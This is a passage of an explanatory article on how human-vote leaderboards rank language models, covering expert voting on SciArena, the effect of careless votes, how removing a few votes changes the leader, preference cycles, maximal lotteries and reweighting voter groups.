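The length effect on SciArena is equivalent to about 25 rating points for one standard deviation, compared with 43 points in Arena's 2024 analysis. Researchers evidently still favored longer answers, but less strongly. In a literature review, a longer answer may also cover more of the literature.

The last row of the table is the best evidence that expert voters notice what others miss. Search Arena's users rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, while SciArena's voters penalized irrelevant citations. Expertise may not be the only cause of this difference. Researchers asking about papers have more reason to check the references than someone looking for a restaurant, and SciArena's references are papers in the researchers' own field. A language model sorted the citations into supporting and irrelevant, and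 it will have made some mistakes.

OpenAI's o3 came first on SciArena. To find out why, Zhao and colleagues examined 200 votes between o3 and other leading models, mainly in engineering. They identified four strengths: fuller explanations of the cited papers, more precise professional vocabulary, clearer structure and wider coverage. Most of these are matters of detail and presentation, which critics also accuse Arena's public of rewarding, but SciArena's voters are researchers, who can tell whether the detail is relevant and the vocabulary correct. The answers that lost or that voters rejected had faults such as claims that conflicted with the cited papers and misunderstood terms, as well as missing detail and poor structure.

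SciArena ranks models differently from Arena. On SciArena, o3 led eighth-placed Gemini 2.5 Pro by 90 points, which means winning about 63% of battles between them. Gemini was 9 points ahead on Arena's list with equally weighted fields. The expertise of the researchers who vote on SciArena is only one possible cause of the difference, because SciArena also gives both models the same sources, removes formatting from their answers and restricts questions to scientific literature.

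Language models are a poor substitute for these voters. Zhao and colleagues had models predict the researchers' choices in 2,000 battles that had a winner. The best model, o3, was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the earlier Berkeley test, GPT-4 agreed with the students on 76% to 81% of battles, about as often as the crowd did, but the better model was usually obvious in those battles.

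### Whose judgment should count

When an expert overrules a voter, the expert may be correcting a mistake or replacing the voter's taste with their own. The person who voted for the answer with the wrong cake pan would presumably change their vote after learning the facts, since they wanted the cake to fit. The visitor with the biology question might not, because whether a short answer is better than an explanation doesn't depend on facts about plants.

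Expert judgments deserve the most weight when an answer is useful mainly because it is correct and the person asking can't tell whether it is, as with questions about drug doses, tax rules, legal deadlines or unfamiliar research. Coding is a mixed case because users can check whether a program runs, but it may still contain a security flaw that only a specialist would notice.

It matters little that experts are a small and unusual group when they are judging factual errors. A few accountants are enough to identify a wrong tax rate, because the rate doesn't depend on who is asking. In the planted-error study, graduates penalized false statements far more than crowd workers did. This supports giving such judges more weight on facts, even though most people don't have a master's degree.

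The objection is much stronger for tone, humour, fiction, personal letters and the right amount of detail. The user is the authority on these, and an expert who didn't write the prompt has to guess what the user wanted. Expertise can even make someone a worse judge. SciArena's researchers liked o3's professional vocabulary, but a patient might find it hard to follow. If only doctors voted on answers to patients' questions, the ranking could favour models that give accurate answers that patients misunderstand.

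When the experts are also the users, as when a university chooses a literature tool for its researchers or a hospital chooses a model for its doctors, the institution can reasonably ignore the general public's votes. But the experts who voted may not represent their profession. SciArena's first voters all had experience with AI tools, so its ranking may not suit researchers who have avoided them. The lower agreement in the humanities and social sciences also suggests that no single ranking will suit everyone in those fields.

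Experts can also realistically check only a sample of the votes. At four minutes per battle, rejudging the 9.2 million votes on Arena's text leaderboard would take about 600,000 hours, or around 300 years of full-time work for one person. Experts could use a sample to estimate how often each model makes serious errors in each field, and the crowd could continue to judge answers on other grounds.

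Anyone who combines crowd votes with expert judgments has to decide how many votes a model should lose for an error. Most people would probably reject an answer that gives a wrong drug dose, however well it reads, but many might still prefer the more entertaining answer if it only misplaces a line from a film. A doctor can say how dangerous a mistake is, but how much accuracy to give up for an answer that people enjoy or understand is a matter of preference, and experts have no special claim to more weight than anyone else on that question.

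## How much careless votes and the method of counting matter

Experts can recheck only a small sample of Arena's votes, so most careless votes stay in the count. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) simulated how much such votes can change a ranking. They started with a public release of about 55,000 Arena votes on 64 models and assumed that careful people had cast them all. They then replaced some with random votes, as if visitors had clicked without reading, and tracked the ranks of three models.

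| Model | Original rank | 1% random votes | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved five places in opposite directions, and the third was at its original rank. Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places at 5% and rose five at 10%, which looks more like chance than a steady effect.

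Random votes pull every result towards 50%. A model that wins 60% of its battles against another wins 59% once a tenth of the votes are coin flips, and its lead drops from 70 points to 63. All the gaps shrink in about the same proportion, so this alone doesn't change the order. But random votes also add noise. Together, the three models took part in less than 10% of the battles, or at most about 1,900 each on average. Replacing a tenth of those votes with coin flips would move a score by up to about 5 points either way, which is less than the margin of error of about ±16 points it already had because of the small sample. The models moved several places because the scores in the middle of the list were close together.

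Zhao, Rush and Goyal say they cannot estimate the real share of careless votes. Careless votes may also distort the ranking more than random votes would, because someone who skims may still favour the longer answer. Suppose that 10% of voters always pick the longer answer, and that model A is no better than its opponents but writes the longer answer in 80% of its battles. A then wins 53% of its battles (0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 80%) and leads by 21 rating points.

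Careless voting affects representativeness when it is more common in one group than in another. If half of a group's votes are random, that group's preferences count for about half as much as its number of votes suggests.

Careless votes are difficult to remove because they look like honest disagreement. In a small test, Zhao, Rush and Goyal asked four computer science students to rate answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time and clear guidelines, but they agreed little more often than by chance. A filter that discards votes for disagreeing with the majority would also discard unusual tastes, which a representative ranking needs. The researchers suggest asking voters to explain their choices, which might make careless voters think harder or abstain.

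### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. They estimated how much each vote affected the difference between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the scores to check the result. This check confirmed every change they report, but the method can miss others.

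Removing two votes from the same Arena release swapped the first and second models, both preview versions of GPT-4. In each vote, one of the previews had lost to a much weaker model. Vicuna-13B won on a prompt about making an installable Python package, and StripedHyena-Nous-7B won on one about C++ projects for a student's CV. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, it rated the preview's answer clearly better both times. MIT News reports that Tamara Broderick, one of the researchers, thinks user error may explain many of the influential votes.

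That may be true, but the search would find votes like these even if everyone voted carefully. A vote's influence depends on how surprising it is. If the Bradley-Terry scores give a model a 95% chance of winning, a loss is 0.95 away from the expected result, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal opponent. For a strong model with 2,000 battles, removing one such upset raises its score by about 0.4 points. The two GPT-4 previews were therefore probably less than a point apart.

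Huang and colleagues ran the same check on sports results and on other platforms, including Vision Arena, which covers questions about images, and WebDev Arena, which covers web applications. They also checked MT-bench, a fixed set of 80 questions whose human judges were mostly graduate students.

| Data | Removals that change first place | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
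| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more stable because of its expert judges and carefully written questions. Its small field may matter as much, since with only six models the leader may have been further ahead. The basketball result supports this explanation. Careless voting plays no part in basketball, but removing a few games still changes the top team because the best teams are so close. On Arena, the researchers had to remove 38 votes to change the leader after excluding all battles involving the second-placed model, and 63 after excluding those involving any model in second to fifth place.

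The two-vote result is also a worst case. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the Arena votes at random, about 575 each time, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. When they removed 0.1%, it stayed the same in 97. Arena's confidence intervals already show some near-ties. When the researchers let models with overlapping intervals share a rank, they had to remove 29 votes to change which models ranked first.

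Arena has far more votes now, but a new top model may have received few of them. In early November 2026, the top model on the overall list had 4,273 votes and led by 4 points. By the same arithmetic, removing a few dozen well-chosen votes would erase that lead.

Narrow gaps matter for representativeness because a small group of voters can decide the order. If model A leads model B by 4 points, A wins 50.6% of their battles. If one group casts 5% of those votes and chooses A 65% of the time, everyone else chooses A only 49.8% of the time, so A would rank below B without that group. Dishonest voters can also exploit narrow gaps. Other researchers have found that a few hundred manipulated votes could significantly change the top of Arena's ranking.

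### Preferences that no single list can represent

Even careful votes from a representative group can be hard to summarize as a ranked list. A Bradley-Terry ranking gives each model one score, so if A leads B by 50 points and B leads C by 50, A must lead C by 100. When voters disagree, their combined votes may not fit this pattern.

Suppose that three groups of equal size rank three models as follows.

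| Group | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two-thirds of the voters prefer A to B (groups 1 and 3), two-thirds prefer B to C (groups 1 and 2), and two-thirds prefer C to A (groups 2 and 3). This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the 18th-century French mathematician who described it. Each group ranks the models consistently, but whichever model a list puts first, two-thirds of the voters prefer one of the others to it.

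If every pair of models meets equally often, the Bradley-Terry scores are all equal, and the formula predicts 50% for contests that end 67 to 33. If A and B meet twice as often as the other pairs, A comes out 23 points ahead of C, and C 23 points ahead of B. This ranking puts both adjacent pairs in the wrong order, because two-thirds of the voters prefer C to A and B to C. Arena gives less weight to battles that appear more often, which should reduce this effect but can't produce a correct ranking from a cycle.

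Cycles should be more common on longer lists. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) derives a minimum probability that n options contain at least one cycle:

1 − (17/18)^(n/3)

with n/3 rounded down. This gives at least 29% for 20 models and more than 99.9% for the 427 on Arena's text leaderboard. The result assumes that people's orders of preference are random, though, and real voters agree about a great deal. Most of them prefer a current model to one from 2023.

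Arena's early votes show only weak evidence of cycles. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) analysed 33,000 conversations covering 20 models. Each of the top five models beat every model below it. There was a cycle among three low-ranked models: GPT4All beat RWKV by 2 votes, RWKV beat ChatGLM by 20, and ChatGLM beat GPT4All by 2. Changing a couple of votes in either of the closer matchups would have broken the cycle.

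*Beyond Arrow* (2026) found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a standard knowledge test, but its "voters" were measurements such as accuracy, speed and output length. These often conflict, since a fast model may be less accurate. The paper also searched many combinations of measurements and models for a cycle, so its result doesn't show how often groups of people produce one.

### A lottery instead of a list

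Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, recommend an approach that doesn't need a single order. A maximal lottery gives each model a probability, chosen so that no single model beats a random draw from the lottery more than half of the time. If pᵢ is the probability of model i, the condition is

p₁M₁ⱼ + p₂M₂ⱼ + … + pₘMₘⱼ ≥ 0 for every model j

where m is the number of models and Mᵢⱼ is model i's margin over model j: the share of votes for i minus the share for j, counting only votes with a winner.

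In the example with three groups, the lottery gives each model a probability of one-third. Against A, it ties when it draws A, loses by a margin of 1/3 when it draws B, and wins by 1/3 when it draws C. Its expected margin is therefore zero, and the same holds against B and C.

When the margins differ, the probabilities also differ. In the cycle from Arena's early votes, GPT4All gets 83% and the other two models get about 8% each, because GPT4All's only loss within the cycle was by 2 votes. If one model beats all the others by majority, it gets 100%.

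A company could use the probabilities to decide which model answers each request. Someone who wants only one model could treat the models with a positive probability as a top group. Adding weaker copies of a model doesn't change the probabilities of the others, so a developer can't push rivals down by entering several versions.

A maximal lottery can still depend heavily on who votes. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, each time by 80 to 20. Spanish speakers differ only in preferring model 3 to model 1, also by 80 to 20, so their preferences form a cycle. If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, model 1 beats both others and the lottery gives it a probability of 100%. If they cast 49%, model 3 narrowly beats model 1, and model 1's probability drops to about 50%.

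#### The robust version

A robust lottery protects against such shifts. Khalaf and colleagues first set a limit, between 0 and 1, on how much weight can move from some groups to others relative to the mix in the votes. They then choose the lottery with the best worst-case result across every allowed mix and every opponent. At 0 the method gives the ordinary maximal lottery, and at 1 any single group could be the whole population.

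With the setting at 1, the best lottery for the English and Spanish speakers draws model 1 two-thirds of the time and model 2 one-third.

| Lottery | Lowest win rate with English speakers | Lowest win rate with Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 only | 50% | 20% |
| Each model one-third | 30% | 50% |
| Model 1 two-thirds, model 2 one-third | 40% | 40% |

The robust lottery accepts a somewhat worse result for one group to avoid a very bad result for another. This suits a public service that wants to serve every group tolerably well, but it is less suitable for ranking average preference because a small group can affect the result as much as a large one.

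Khalaf and colleagues applied both methods to 37,109 Arena votes on 23 models from April to July 2025, grouping voters by the language of their prompts. The ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro. A robust lottery divided the probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. In votes set aside for testing, robust lotteries improved the result for the worst-served language group and made it slightly worse for the best-served groups.

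#### How often groups prefer opposite models

Khalaf and colleagues also measured how often language groups disagree about which of two models is better. They report reversal rates of 42% to 47% for the five most disputed pairs of models on Arena. In most of these pairs, English speakers preferred one model and speakers of Polish, Russian and Chinese preferred the other.

These rates are a poor measure of how strongly groups disagree. Khalaf and colleagues define the rate as the chance that two different groups, drawn in proportion to their votes, prefer opposite models. But the published numbers match a calculation that can draw the same group twice. For Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4, English speakers cast 54 votes and the other groups cast 32, and 2 × (54/86) × (32/86) is 0.467, the reported rate. Calculated this way, the rate can't exceed 50%. It depends only on how many votes come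 from the groups that prefer each model, so a group that prefers a model by 51 to 49 counts as much as one that prefers it by 80 to 20.

In the five pairs, each language other than English also has only 5 to 30 votes, so many of the apparent preferences could be luck. If two models are equally good, all three smaller groups will disagree with English speakers by chance one time in eight. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so a search for the most disputed pairs would probably find several like these even if there were no real difference between languages.

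Khalaf and colleagues made the same calculation for 15 models on HUMAINE, the leaderboard based on recruited panels. They describe the differences between ethnic groups and between political groups as substantial, but show the rates only in a chart, without the numbers. The samples are again small, with the smallest ethnic group casting 1,392 votes, or about 13 for each of the 105 pairs of models. The political comparison also combines supporters of American and British parties, so some of the disagreement may be between countries.

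### The cost of reweighting

Reweighting by group keeps the familiar list, at the price of a larger random error. Survey researchers express this price as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted votes that would be just as precise:

effective sample = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In the earlier example of two groups that cast 80% and 20% of the votes, the weights were 0.625 and 2.5. Over 1,000 votes, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5² = 1,562.5, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 1,562.5 = 640 votes. Reweighting reduces precision as much as discarding 360 votes would, and the margin of error grows from about ±22 points to ±27.

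Reweighting is easily worth the loss of precision in that example, because the unweighted result was 63 points off. It may not be when the groups differ less. If their support for a model differs by only 2 percentage points, the unweighted result is off by about 4 points. With 1,000 votes, the typical random error is 11 points without weights and 14 with them, so reweighting makes the estimate worse on average. With 100,000 votes, the random error is close to 1 point either way, and reweighting helps.

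Reweighting shrinks the effective sample sharply when a group is rare among voters but common in the population. People aged 55 and over make up 7.4% of SEAL Showdown's users and 38% of American adults. If votes came in the same proportions as users, reweighting 1,000 of them to match the adult population would give each older person's vote a weight of about 5 and leave an effective sample of about 420 votes.

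#### What the weights assume

Khalaf and colleagues could group Arena's voters only by language, because the release records no other trait. Even if it recorded more, reweighting would work only if the voters in each group resembled the non-voters. For example, an older person who uses Arena may be a retired engineer, and a weight of 5 counts that engineer's vote five times, in place of votes from older people who may never have written a program.

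When this assumption fails, reweighting can make the result worse. Suppose that older people cast 20% of the votes but make up half of the target population. Among younger people, 55% support model A, whether they vote or not. Among older people, 65% of those who vote support A, but only 35% of the whole group does.

| Result | Support for A |
|---|---|
| Votes as cast | 57% |
| Reweighted to equal halves | 60% |
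| Whole target population | 45% |

The weights correct for having too few older voters but give more influence to the unusual older people who did vote. Using more traits, such as occupation and experience with chatbots, could make the assumption more plausible. But each added trait divides the votes into smaller groups, some of which will have very few voters or none.

### Separate rankings and short surveys

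A leaderboard could instead publish a separate ranking for each group. Nobody would then have to decide how much each group should count, and readers could choose the group that seems most relevant to them. But each ranking would rely only on its own group's votes. With 200 votes from the smaller group, the margin of error for its ranking is about ±48 points, compared with ±27 for the reweighted total. Most people cast far too few votes to support individual rankings. Separate rankings also don't remove self-selection, since a ranking for older people still reflects only the older people who voted.

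Both methods need information about voters, which a short survey of their age, work and experience with chatbots could provide. With about 2,400 answers from a random sample, Arena could estimate any group's share to within 2 percentage points. To reweight the ranking, Arena would also have to link the answers to votes, and it could use only the votes of people who had answered. The questions might drive some voters away.

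A survey also puts voters' privacy at risk. Arena already releases the text of prompts, in which people may describe an illness or a dispute at work. A colleague could recognize the writer if an age and occupation appeared beside such a prompt. Arena could reduce this risk by making the questions optional, using broad categories, and keeping the answers separate from the conversations.

Outside researchers could test different weights without seeing the conversations. For a plain Bradley-Terry ranking, they need only the number of times each model beat each of the others within each group. Arena could publish those totals, merging any groups small enough that the numbers might identify someone.
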